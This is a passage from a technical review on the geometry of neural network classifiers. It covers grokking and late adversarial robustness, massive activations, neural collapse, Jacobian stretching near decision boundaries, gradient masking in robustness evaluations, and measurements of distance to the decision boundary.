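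The proof that flatness implies robustness covers only networks with a single input. Suppose that the output at $\bar x$ is greater than $\gamma$ and that the density of the data is at least $p$ everywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\bar x$. To reach zero within that distance, the output would have to fall by more than $\gamma$, which would make the total variation greater than $p\gamma$. If the total variation is at most $p\gamma$, there is therefore no adversarial example within $\varepsilon$. This argument fails for images with 784 pixels, because the path from an image to an adversarial example may pass through inputs outside the data distribution, and the total variation, as an average over the data, does not limit the steepness there.

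The experiments also only partly support the first link. Patel and Montúfar trained four-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images. With starting weights twice the usual size, local complexity and total variation fell together late in training while accuracy on adversarial examples rose. With ordinary starting weights, local complexity still fell and this accuracy still rose, but total variation did not always fall, and in one run it rose sharply. They attribute this to growth in $C$, which the bound allows. If robustness can improve without the output becoming flatter at the data, flatness can't be the whole explanation.

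In contrast to the earlier results, they found that stronger weight decay made the late fall in local complexity happen sooner in a network with one hidden layer. They also prove that local complexity in such a network hardly changes if the parameters hardly move, so lazy training should produce no migration.

### Re-tests with stronger attacks

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can miss a nearby adversarial example when the loss is flat around the input. Patel and Montúfar mention this difficulty for attackers as a reason why low total variation matters for robustness, but it is also a reason to doubt the robustness measurements. The ResNet-18's near-perfect robustness would be exceptional, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a stronger test, reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10 per cent accuracy.

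AutoAttack combines four attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that one of them, Square, needs no gradients, so flat regions around the inputs are unlikely to inflate the measured accuracy. Humayun and colleagues report in their appendix that accuracy under AutoAttack also rose during grokking.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report a broader re-test. They write that the 2024 study used only PGD, but they overlook the check in that study's appendix. In the re-test, accuracy under AutoAttack rose late in training in image classifiers and in a small language model, while local complexity fell. The effect occurred even though the vision transformers and the language models kept their layer normalisation.

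Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) had found the opposite in *GrokAlign*. They trained a network with six convolutional layers, with weight decay and no bias terms, on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps. Its accuracy under AutoAttack declined as training went on. All three researchers from the 2024 study also worked on *GrokAlign*.

| Network and data | Study | Attack radius | Late change in accuracy under AutoAttack |
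|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Fahradyan and colleagues | 0.03 | Rises |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Fahradyan and colleagues | 0.0025 | Rises |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette | Fahradyan and colleagues | 0.0025 | Rises |
| GPT-style model, Shakespeare | Fahradyan and colleagues | 0.01 | Rises |
| Convolutional, part of CIFAR-10 | Walker and colleagues | 0.016 | Falls |

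The difference in radii may explain part of the disagreement. The CIFAR-10 results of Fahradyan and colleagues improved at a radius of 0.0025, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The usual test radius for colour images is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is more than twelve times as large. A network could become robust at the smaller radius late in training and still have no robustness at the radius Walker and colleagues used. Their network also differed in architecture, loss function and amount of training data, so the radius may not be the only cause.

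Fahradyan and colleagues attacked language models by changing the vectors that represent the input tokens, and did not use Square on these models. The three remaining attacks all use gradients, so these results don't rule out the problem that affects PGD. All the gradient attacks also used only ten steps and five restarts, and a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

### Massive activations

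Fahradyan and colleagues also propose a mechanism in which massive activations push the data away from the borders. These are a few hidden activations that, in many trained networks, grow several orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

A unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias receives an input of 0.04 when the incoming activations are 1 and −0.7, so a tiny change could switch it off. If the first activation grows to 100, the input is 59.4, and no small change can switch it off. When the same large activation reaches every layer, it can keep most units on or off, so the network is linear over a wide area around the data. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation has this effect in fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The proof doesn't cover attention or normalisation layers, and the activation required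 can grow exponentially with depth.

To test the mechanism, they set the few largest activations in trained models to zero and repeated the attack. They recorded the share of predictions, correct or not, that stayed the same under attack.

| Model | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 71.9% → 59.4% | 39.8% → 21.9% | 47.6 → 62.0 |
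| GPT-style model | 63.5% → 26.0% | 59.4% → 2.0% | 11.7 → 43.1 |
| Pythia 160M (language model) | 41.2% → 21.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% | 2,483 → 3,256 |

In a fully connected MNIST network, removing the largest activation before the last layer increased the number of regions in a slice from 3,083 to 4,558. Setting the same number of random activations to zero changed very little.

The experiment is good evidence that massive activations keep borders away from the data. It is weaker evidence that this makes the models robust, because removing the activations also damaged the models badly. A damaged model may have small differences between its top two logits and change its predictions easily, regardless of where the borders are. Removing other activations until accuracy falls by the same amount would be a better control than removing a few at random.

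Massive activations also can't be the general cause of late robustness if they need residual connections to spread, because Humayun and colleagues observed late robustness in ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks, which lack them. Massive activations may need these connections, since Fahradyan and colleagues found that in a network without them, the activations appeared in the first layer and faded in later ones.

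### Does the migration cause the robustness?

Humayun and colleagues conclude that networks become robust because the borders migrate. Their main evidence is that the second fall in local complexity always came before or during the rise in accuracy on adversarial examples. The ramp shows why this timing is not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose there are training inputs at −1 and 1, and the kinks move from ±2 to ±⅓ while the flat parts stay at the same height. The borders migrate from outside the data towards the decision boundary, and the slope at the training inputs falls from 0.5 to 0. But the boundary stays at $x = 0$, so the boundary distance of both inputs stays 1. PGD with a radius of 1.5 would succeed before the migration and could fail afterwards, although the classifier is no more robust.

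In an image classifier, the decision boundary may move at the same time as the borders of the linear regions, and the AutoAttack results suggest that it moves slightly away from some images. Tracking the same images' distance from the boundary throughout training would show this directly, whereas accuracy at one radius shows only how many images cross a threshold.

Batch normalisation comes closest to a causal experiment, because it suppresses both the migration and the late robustness. But it also changes the scale of the activations and the course of training. Other properties also change along with the borders. Patel and Montúfar found that the hidden layers of an MNIST network became sensitive to fewer input directions at about the time local complexity fell and accuracy on adversarial examples rose.

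Walker and colleagues attribute late robustness to the direction of the Jacobian rather than the number of borders. Suppose the network responds only to changes along one direction $v$ near an input $x$, and its local linear form has no constant term. The distance to the decision boundary is then $v \cdot x / \lVert v \rVert$, as long as the linear form holds that far. This distance is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as $x$. In their convolutional network, training with weight decay alone did not produce this alignment, and robustness declined. Adding a penalty on the size of the Jacobian produced both alignment and better robustness. The penalty also makes the network less sensitive in every direction, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

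*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that prolonged adversarial training can increase the loss on adversarial examples even while the ordinary training loss keeps falling. Researchers therefore often stop early, when accuracy on attacked validation images is highest.

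## Stretching and the separation of classes

By the last hidden layer, a trained classifier has usually moved images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. If classes are compact and well separated there, the network must have stretched the input space somewhere between them. This helps explain why many experiments find high stretching between classes, but it doesn't show that the stretching peaks on the decision boundary.

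### The path-length argument

Take two inputs $a$ and $b$ from different classes and a path $\gamma(t)$ that leads from $a$ to $b$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The feature map turns this path into a curve from $\Phi(a)$ to $\Phi(b)$. No curve is shorter than the straight line between its ends, so

$$\lVert \Phi(b) - \Phi(a) \rVert \;\leq\; \int_0^1 \lVert J(\gamma(t))\, \gamma'(t) \rVert\, dt \;\leq\; \int_0^1 \sigma_1(\gamma(t))\, \lVert \gamma'(t) \rVert\, dt.$$

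The middle expression is the length of the curve in feature space. The last expression replaces the stretching along the path with the maximum stretching at each point, which is at least as large.

If the inputs are 10 apart and their features are 5 apart, the average stretching along the straight line between the inputs must be at least 0.5. A network could stretch the whole line evenly by 0.5, so separation alone doesn't require a peak. But if the classes are also compact, and the network stretches the line by at most 0.1 along 9 of its 10 units, those 9 units contribute at most 0.9 to the feature distance. The remaining unit must then be stretched by at least 4.1 on average.

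The inequality holds for every path, so no path can go around the stretched region. A longer path through the gap can still have a lower average stretch.

The decision boundary can still lie outside the steep part. Suppose the features move along a straight line, and the network stretches the input line by a factor of 4.1 between positions 2 and 2.5 and between 7.5 and 8, and by 0.1 everywhere else. The feature distance is again 5. If the output layer assigns each input to the nearer end in feature space, the boundary is at position 5, where the factor is only 0.1. If the two steep intervals were joined, the boundary would have to lie inside them, because the flat parts move the features by at most 0.9 and the boundary is 2.5 from either end.

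The argument also concerns only the direction of the path, so the volume element may still be lower between the classes than inside them.

The inequality also doesn't show whether stretching causes separation or follows from it, since it compares two properties of the same network at the same moment. Stretching doesn't guarantee separation either. If the network bends the steep unit-length segment into a closed loop of length 4.1, the average stretching is 4.1, but the two ends of the segment have the same features.

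### Neural collapse

The argument depends on compactness, which is part of a pattern called neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports this pattern in networks that kept training after they had fitted their training data. The last-layer features of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with the largest equal angles possible between them. For $K$ classes the cosine of this angle is $-1/(K-1)$, so two means point in opposite directions and ten means are 96.4 degrees apart. The output weights line up with the means, and the classifier eventually chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features.

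A common measure of the shrinking is the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means, which is zero at full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that this ratio is about $10^{-4}$ on MNIST but more than 1 on a subsample of ImageNet. Classes are therefore compact on easy tasks but not on some hard ones. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the training algorithm also affects whether collapse occurs.

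Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that collapse is nearly optimal for certain deep networks with a penalty on the size of the weights. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ with the number of blocks $L$. The proof concerns the best possible weights, not the ones that training finds, but it agrees with experiments on networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained on digits, small photographs and film reviews, where the deeper networks collapsed more. The researchers don't expect collapse in language models that learn to predict the next token, because the same text can have many correct continuations.

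A collapsed network can still have a lot of stretching inside a class, because collapse describes the features of the training examples, while stretching depends on how the features change between them. For example, as $n$ grows, the feature map $\Phi(x) = \sin(n^2 x)/n$ sends every input toward zero, so the collapse becomes perfect, but the stretching at $x = 0$ equals $n$ and grows without limit. A trained network is probably much smoother than this, but that is an extra assumption, which the theorem of Súkeník and colleagues doesn't establish. For ResNets, the theorem requires only that no two training inputs are identical, so it also covers images with random labels, where the examples of a class don't occupy a region of their own.

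The reverse inference, from low stretching to compact classes, is safer. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure the geometric complexity $\mathrm{GC}$, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the Jacobian, averaged over the data. They assume a Poincaré inequality, which states that the variance of any smooth function of the inputs is at most a constant $c$ times its average squared gradient. For $k$ equally common classes whose means are $d_{ij}$ apart in feature space, they obtain

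$$\mathrm{NC} \leq \frac{c\, \mathrm{GC}}{k-1} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}^2},$$

where $\mathrm{NC}$ is the within-class variance divided by the squared distance between class means, averaged over pairs of classes.

As stated, the bound assumes a Poincaré inequality over the whole data distribution, which makes it too weak to establish collapse. The total variance of the features includes the variance between class means, so $c\,\mathrm{GC}$ must be at least as large as the variance between class means. For ten equally spaced classes, this keeps the right-hand side above 2, while full collapse means $\mathrm{NC} = 0$. If the Poincaré inequality instead holds within each class, the same bound follows without this lower limit, and low stretching at the data makes the classes compact.

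Munn and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and a stronger weight penalty each reduced geometric complexity and increased neural collapse in a 13-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, as expected. They measured stretching at the images themselves but not in the gaps between classes, so the result supports only the part of the path-length argument about compression inside classes.

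### Classes that the network has never seen

In *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation*, Park, Park and colleagues (2022) use path lengths to explain open-set recognition, in which a classifier must reject images that belong to none of its training classes. Networks can do this to some extent without seeing unknown classes in training. Park and colleagues attribute part of this ability to the Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values. They argue that pulling each known class together lowers the norm inside those classes, and that pushing the classes apart raises it in the rest of the input space.

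The first half of the proof needs a limit on how sharply the features can vary, as the sine example shows. The second half assumes most of what it is meant to prove. For example, it assumes that pushing two classes apart always lengthens the part of the straight path's image that lies outside the known classes. But a curved image 8 units long, with its ends 3 apart, can become a straight line of length 5, which is shorter even though the classes are further apart. The path-length inequality only sets a minimum length for the image, so a network whose image starts well above that minimum can separate its classes without any more stretching.

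In experiments, the Jacobian norm was higher in the middle of straight lines between images of two known classes than near the ends. Before training, the norm did not differ between known and unknown classes. Training raised it for both, but more for the unknown classes. The rise for known classes contradicts the theory, and Park and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between pulling each class together and pushing different classes apart.

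The ratio of spread within classes to distance between them settled early in training. The difference in Jacobian norm between known and unknown classes rose more slowly and grew fastest at the end. Most of the relative separation was therefore in place before most of the contrast in stretching, so the contrast is unlikely to have produced the separation, though the absolute distances between classes were still growing late in training.

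Park and colleagues then designed a training loss to push classes further apart. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, scales all feature vectors to length one and requires a minimum angle between classes. They compared it with ordinary cross-entropy on five benchmarks. In one, the network learns six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and must reject the other four. In another, it learns 20 classes of small ImageNet photographs and must reject 180. The score is the probability that the network rates a random image from an unknown class as more likely to be unknown than a random image from a learned class, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

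| Other training components | Cross-entropy | Loss with stronger separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Weight decay | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Weight decay, altered copies of images | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus a task of recognising rotated images | 86.7% | 90.9% |

The new loss helped in three of the four comparisons and made little or no difference with weight decay alone. These scores are only indirect evidence about stretching, because Park and colleagues detected unknown images by their loss rather than their Jacobian norm. The norm took a lot of computation and separated known from unknown images less well than the loss did. Across trained models, a larger difference in norm was correlated with better detection, strongly on CIFAR-10 but only weakly on images of house numbers. Park and colleagues describe the norm as one of several factors, since two classes can have different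 features and the same norm.

This work also covers a much larger region than the decision boundary. An unknown image can lie far from every boundary between known classes and still have a high Jacobian norm. This result fits the path-length argument, which predicts stretching outside the compact classes, better than it fits a narrow ridge of stretching along the boundary.

### Does magnification improve generalisation?

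Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether enlarging the space near decision boundaries generally helps a classifier on new data. The original reason to expect a benefit was that Amari and Wu's modified kernels reduced the error on a small artificial problem. But Zavatone-Veth and colleagues warn that a network could also overfit its geometry and become too sensitive to small changes in the input.

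Accuracy depends only on the predicted classes, and Panahi and colleagues show that two networks can have the same boundary but different stretching. Stretching therefore does not itself make a trained network more accurate. It could improve accuracy only by making training more likely to find a good boundary.

Magnification near a network's own decision boundary can't be enough for it to classify new images accurately. Large networks can memorise random labels. If two neighbouring images with different random labels are 1 apart in input space and 5 apart in feature space, the network must stretch the space between them by a factor of at least 5 on average. Such a network strongly stretches the space between its classes but does no better than chance on new images.

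There is a better theoretical case for compression within classes. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, derive a bound on the error that depends on how spread out the features of each class are over all possible inputs, not just the training examples. For two classes, if the mean of a class is at distance $m$ from the boundary in feature space and its variance is $V$, the network misclassifies at most a share

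$$\frac{V}{V + m^2}$$

of its members. With $m = 1$, reducing the variance from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

They tested the idea on a four-layer digit classifier with large starting weights, which fits its training set long before it does well on new digits. The variance within the training classes fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted the training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen sooner. Their theory predicts this, because the time this collapse in variance takes is inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the time needed to fit the data doesn't depend on it.

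In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network needs collapse to generalise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewards spread within classes and small distances between class means. The term prevented collapse, but validation accuracy stayed the same. In a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, the classes also began to tighten while the network was still only memorising its training examples.

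The two results are compatible, because tight classes can be sufficient for low error without being necessary. The extra term also counts spread in every direction of feature space, though at most nine directions affect the prediction, so the network could have satisfied the term mostly with spread that doesn't affect its output. Measuring spread only along the directions that affect the prediction would show whether the compression relevant to it had disappeared. Tight training classes don't guarantee low error on new images, since a network can collapse its training set perfectly and still send new images to the wrong class mean. *CÆNL* (2026) reports theoretical work showing that collapse can coexist with poor generalisation when the signal in the data is weak.

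Munn and colleagues found in their experiments that networks with less stretching at the data had higher test accuracy. They also prove an error bound that grows with the geometric complexity, and in their plot it lies close to the measured error. However, the plot sets the constant $c$ to about 1,000, a lower limit they estimated from their own experiments, so the true bound could be much looser.

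These studies link generalisation to low stretching or tight features where the data are, but they don't isolate the effect of high stretching at the boundary. Panahi and colleagues come closer to isolating it with a fine-tuning method that concentrates hidden-layer stretching around the boundary. The method left accuracy nearly unchanged on their problem of two interleaved crescents.

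## Stretching and adversarial vulnerability

A network's accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary its inputs fall, but its vulnerability to adversarial examples also depends on how far the inputs are from the boundary. Researchers have argued both that stretching near the boundary makes adversarial attacks easier and that it makes them harder.

### Two opposed arguments

Stretching the input space could make a network more vulnerable because a small adversarial change moves the representation further in stretched regions. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues link their concern about an overfitted geometry to adversarial vulnerability but leave the question open.

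Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, argue the opposite. They trained digit classifiers with a penalty that saturates the units, pushing them onto the flat parts of their activation functions. They then blended pairs of digits pixel by pixel and used the Fisher information to measure how fast the output probabilities changed along the path. This speed varied smoothly in ordinary networks, but in saturated networks it was close to zero along most of the path and peaked sharply where the predicted class changed. At these peaks, only one singular value of the Jacobian grew, compared with several in ordinary networks. They infer that attackers get little help from the flat regions and have few directions to exploit at the transitions.

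The networks were tested with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The amount was 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the attacked digits.

| Network | Ordinary training | Training on adversarial examples | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid units | 0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
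| Fully connected, ReLU units | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| Convolutional | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

The saturated networks also withstood most attacks that took many gradient steps towards a chosen wrong class. In one case, 30 million steps did not turn a 3 into a 7.

### Steepness does not move the boundary

Both arguments are about how steep the network is, but robustness depends on where the boundary lies. If we replace the logit $z$ of a two-class network with $s(z)$, where $s$ is any increasing function with $s(0) = 0$, all predictions and distances to the boundary stay the same. But the gradient becomes $s'(z)\,\nabla z$, which can be almost any size.

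| Logit | Slope on the boundary | Slope at $x = 1$ | Boundary distance of $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $3x$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| $\tanh(3x)$ | 3 | 0.03 | 1 |
| $\tanh(20x)$ | 20 | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ | 1 |

The first argument is incomplete because stretching can also increase the distance the representation has to cover, so the attacker may gain nothing. Nayebi and Ganguli make the reverse mistake when they suggest that an attacker needs larger input changes when the classes are widely separated in the hidden layers. If the network separates the classes by stretching the space between them, the same input change still crosses the boundary.

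If the shortest successful change has length $D$, the logit has to go from $z(x)$ to zero over that length, so its average slope along the way is at least $|z(x)|/D$. Stretching must therefore be strong where a confident prediction lies close to the boundary, but it can also be strong when the boundary is far away.

If the slope never exceeds $K$ between the input and the boundary, the same inequality guarantees that $D$ is at least $|z(x)|/K$. For $\tanh(3x)$ at $x = 1$, $K$ is 3 and the guaranteed distance is 0.33. A small slope around the data does not guarantee a large distance, because $K$ must also bound the slope on the ridge.

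### The linear estimate of boundary distance

Many attacks and robustness scores use the gradient at the image to estimate how far away the boundary is. For a small change $r$,

$$z(x + r) \approx z(x) + \nabla z(x) \cdot r.$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives all the changes that would reach the boundary if the logit were linear. The shortest of them points along the gradient, and its length is

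$$\hat D(x) = \frac{|z(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z(x) \rVert}.$$

With several classes, $z$ is the predicted class's logit minus a rival class's logit, and the overall estimate is the smallest of the estimates for the individual rivals. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives replaces the length of the gradient.

The logit $\tanh(3x)$ has value 0.995 and slope 0.0296 at $x = 1$. Dividing the value by the slope gives an estimated distance to the decision boundary of about 34, although the true distance is 1. In general, the estimate for this logit is $\sinh(6x)/6$, which grows exponentially with the true distance.

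| True distance | Linear estimate for $\tanh(3x)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 34 |
| 2 | about 13,600 |

A ridge on the boundary always makes the estimated distance too long. Along the straight line from $x$ to the nearest boundary point, the logit's total change is the distance times the average slope. If the logit is steeper everywhere along the way than it is at $x$, the total change is larger than the distance times the slope at $x$, so the estimate is too long. If the logit flattens towards the boundary, the estimate is too short. For $z = x^3$ at $x = 1$, the estimate is ⅓, but the true distance is 1.

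*DeepFool*, the attack that builds on this formula, repeats the step until the label changes. For $\tanh(3x)$, the first step from $x = 1$ lands near −33. The label has changed there, so the attack stops and returns a change 34 times as large as necessary. Searching back along the same line would find the boundary at 0.

Nayebi and Ganguli also make an argument about the boundary's position. They show that the pixel change an attacker needs to fool a linear classifier depends on how the classifier's weights are distributed. In simulations, the required change, measured relative to the average size of an input value, was almost 40 per cent larger with a few very large weights and many tiny ones than with Gaussian weights. This mechanism doesn't require saturation, but the calculation covers only linear classifiers.

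### How vanishing gradients make a network look robust

A gradient-based attack can fail on a network with very flat regions even if the network isn't robust. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated digit classifiers and examined their gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98 per cent of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9 per cent of the images, the whole gradient was zero, so the attack left the image unchanged. The attack succeeded on 62 per cent of the remaining images.

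Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoid units less steep while computing the gradient. This hardly changed the units' outputs but made the gradient usable. They applied the resulting input perturbation to the original network. In the ReLU network the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the output layer's activations instead.

| Saturated network | Unchanged digits | Attack with the network's own gradient | Attack with the stabilised gradient |
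|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU units | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The logit $\tanh(20x)$ shows why this works. At $x = 1$ a computer may return a slope of exactly zero, because $\tanh(20)$ rounds to 1 in 64-bit numbers. Lowering the factor from 20 to 1 gives a slope of 0.42 with the correct sign, and a downhill step of slightly more than 1 crosses the original boundary at $x = 0$.

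Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they do not claim to have broken the original networks. They also repeated only the single-step attack. The longer attacks that failed in Nayebi and Ganguli's study use the same gradients and could have failed for the same reason, but nobody has shown this for those networks.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the general problem of gradient masking, in which a defence works, intentionally or not, by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example because it is tiny or points the wrong way. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the boundary is far away. The CLEVER score was meant to avoid this problem by estimating a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. It uses the gradients at random points around an image to estimate the steepest slope nearby.

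Goodfellow's counterexample gives a network an extra step that rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels per unit of brightness. The network works almost as before, but its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so CLEVER gives it an extremely high robustness score. CLEVER applies only to functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, the random points where CLEVER samples the gradient almost never land on one. The sampling could miss a very narrow ridge of stretching on a decision boundary in the same way.

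*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the score by pointing out that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated final sigmoid does not affect it, and that the random points are likely to reach beyond a small region of masked gradients. But saturated hidden units flatten the logits too, and rounding masks the gradient almost everywhere. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the degree of gradient masking, so that researchers need not design a special attack for every suspicious network.

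### Boundary distances with and without adversarial training

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one, because a changed label proves the boundary is at least that close. Paiton and colleagues used successful attacks to map the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they looked for the shortest change that altered the predicted class and kept all pixel values valid. They then looked for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions.

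They compared two copies of a ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially, with adversarial examples generated and added during training. Their table gives each network's accuracy after image changes of various lengths. Dividing this by the network's accuracy on unchanged images gives the share of the 100 images whose label a change of that length can alter.

| Length of the change | Ordinary, closest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
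|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, moves each value by about one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The median distance to the closest boundary is between 0.1 and 0.25 in the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 in the adversarially trained network, so adversarial training moved the boundary further away. (In the paper's abstract, distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but the measurements and the main text show an increase.) Adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.25 to 90.83 per cent.

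The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one attack direction to the next. Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions in each subspace spanned by the attack directions, and found that the boundary was usually close there too. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad, connected regions around an image rather than isolated pockets. However, they excluded sampled directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. These made up as many as 60 per cent of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Excluding them probably makes the boundary look closer in the sampled directions than it is on average.

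All the distances are upper limits, so the ordinary network's decision boundary is almost certainly close to the inputs, but the adversarially trained network's boundary could be closer than the table shows. The contrast also appeared in a larger network, a WideResNet-70, and on MNIST digits. With ordinary training, a change of length 2 in the closest direction was enough to reach the boundary for 98 per cent of 500 MNIST images, compared with 30 per cent with adversarial training.

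Paiton and colleagues then measured how sharply the boundary bends, using 50 of the CIFAR-10 images and ten directions for each. The curvature in each direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary, so a flat boundary has curvature zero. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both between pairs of test images and next to adversarial examples. Both the curvature and the difference between the two networks were larger within the subspaces that the attack had found than within random ones.

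Curvature, like distance, is a property of the boundary, so replacing $z$ with $s(z)$ doesn't change it. Curvature doesn't determine distance, because a flat boundary can be as close to an image as a curved one. Adversarial training changed both, so we can't tell from the comparison whether flattening the boundary helped move it away from the images. Paiton and colleagues didn't measure stretching, so we also don't know whether the ridge along the boundary became higher or lower.

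### Which directions have close boundaries

An earlier paper, *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), examined why the boundary is close in some directions and far away in others. The data were 10,000 generated points in 100 dimensions, with a single direction that separated the two classes and random noise in all the others. A network with ten hidden layers classified new points perfectly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it.

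Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the input space of images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close to the images in low-frequency directions and far from them in high-frequency ones. When they swapped low and high frequencies in the training images, the pattern largely reversed, so it came mainly from the data rather than the architecture.

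In CIFAR-10 networks, the decision boundary was about equally close in directions of all frequencies. Training on images without high frequencies moved the boundary farther away in high-frequency directions and lowered test accuracy by only about three percentage points. Continuing to train an existing network on the filtered images had the same effect.

A second artificial data set shows that the boundary's position depends on the training examples nearest to it. Points at distances 1 and 3 from the origin belonged to one class, and points at 4 and 5 to the other. When the network was trained on all four groups, its boundary was at an average distance of 3.47. Training on only the groups at 3 and 4 moved the average to 3.50, and training on only those at 1 and 5 moved it to 2.75. The network trained on the groups at 1 and 5 classified those groups perfectly, but it classified only 54.8 per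 cent of the points at 3 and 4 correctly.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further away in directions that the attacks barely used. In an ImageNet network, it increased the distance to the boundary at high frequencies about a hundredfold. In a CIFAR-10 network, the adversarial changes used for training were mostly at low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that small shifts in the training examples can make a network ignore directions it previously relied on. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial versions of 100 training images, the boundary moved much further from those images than from 1,000 others.

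These results show that compression protects a network from changes along a direction if the network is insensitive to that direction everywhere, because the stretching along it is then zero and no change along it can reach the boundary. But a saturated network can be flat at the data and still have a steep boundary a short distance away in the same direction. The largest measured distances to the boundary are less certain than the smallest, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used *DeepFool*, whose linear estimate can greatly overestimate the distance where the gradient is small. They refined the estimate with a search along the line only where they thought it necessary.

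### How far local sensitivity holds

The linear estimate fails for $\tanh(3x)$ because the derivative at an input gives little information about how the output changes over longer steps. Szymkowiak and colleagues used their ratio of actual to predicted squared movement to test how far the local prediction holds in image encoders. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is correct on average.

For $\tanh(3x)$ at $x = 1$, averaged over steps to the left and right, the ratio is 1.2 for a step of 0.1. It peaks at about 990 for a step of 1.3, slightly beyond the boundary. It then falls to 23 for a step of 10, because the tanh can move by at most 2 while the predicted movement keeps growing.

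Szymkowiak and colleagues tested standard and adversarially trained ImageNet encoders, encoders trained on synthetic images, and three untrained networks. They used 64 images, 17 step lengths and 2,048 random directions per image. In every trained encoder, the typical ratio stayed near 1 for short steps, then rose to a peak and fell as the steps lengthened. The untrained networks had no such peak.

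With adversarial training, the peak occurred at steps 10 to 30 times as long as without it. The squared movement predicted for a short step was about 2,000 times smaller, or about 45 times less root-mean-square stretching. Szymkowiak and colleagues attribute the shift of the peak mainly to this reduction. For a single image, however, the prediction is a constant times the squared step length, and changing that constant changes the height of the peak in the ratio of actual to predicted movement, but not its position. The shift must therefore come from how the features actually move over longer steps. The peak's position is also a safer comparison than the local prediction, because multiplying all features by a constant changes the prediction but not the ratio.

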